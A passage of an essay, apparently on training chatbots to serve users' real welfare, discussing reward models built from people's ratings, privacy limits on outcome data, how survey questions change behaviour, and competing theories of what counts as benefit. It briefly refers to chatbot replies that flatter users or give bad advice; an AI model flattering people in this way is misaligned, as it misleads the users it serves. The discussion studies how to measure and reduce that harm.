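Training a chatbot would need far more answers than a study of 1,000 people could supply, so a developer could train separate reward models on the answers about feeling, benefit and choice, and use them to predict other people's answers. Khambatta and colleagues did something similar with data from 898 people. The article that their models ranked first was among a person's real top three at least 55 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for an article picked at random from ten. Such predictions can improve recommendations on average but will often be wrong about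 a particular person.

Privacy is a more serious obstacle for the replies that matter most. To learn whether a reply helped Ruth, the developer has to know about her quarrel and how it turned out. The records would also describe her colleague, who never agreed to take part. The developer could keep the conversation on Ruth's own device and collect only her ratings and a short description of the outcome, but then nobody could check what she reported. People with embarrassing problems might refuse to join, so the study would have too few of the conversations where flattery and bad advice do the most harm.

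The questions may also change what people do. If Ruth has to say how much better off the flattering reply will make her, she may reconsider and not send the message. That could be good for her, but the data would no longer describe users who get the same reply without the question. To measure this, the developer could give some people all three questions, others only one, and others none until the end of the month. Any difference in what the groups did would then come from the questions or from chance.

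### Who decides what counts as benefit

Researchers have to choose which outcome to record, and these studies chose differently. Khambatta and colleagues let people judge for themselves whether they were better off. This respects people's own views of a good life, but someone who has believed a false claim will judge by that claim. Liang and colleagues defined benefit by a requirement and a price. A lie cannot change either, but this definition leaves out everything else a customer might care about.

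In a variant of their stated-preference feed, Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by putting those without hostility towards political opponents first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more tweets from their own side. But the researchers had decided that hostility was bad, at least as much for society's sake as for the reader's. A chatbot company that used such a rule would be adding its own goal to what users wanted.

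For a general chatbot, the outcomes to measure depend on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would track people's moods for months, a desire theorist would ask whether they got what they wanted, and an objective-list theorist would also look at their friendships and knowledge. The developer can record several of these, but to train a model on a single score she has to decide how much each one counts. If she keeps the measures separate in the data, users and outside researchers can at least see which replies do well on one measure and badly on another, and dispute her weights.
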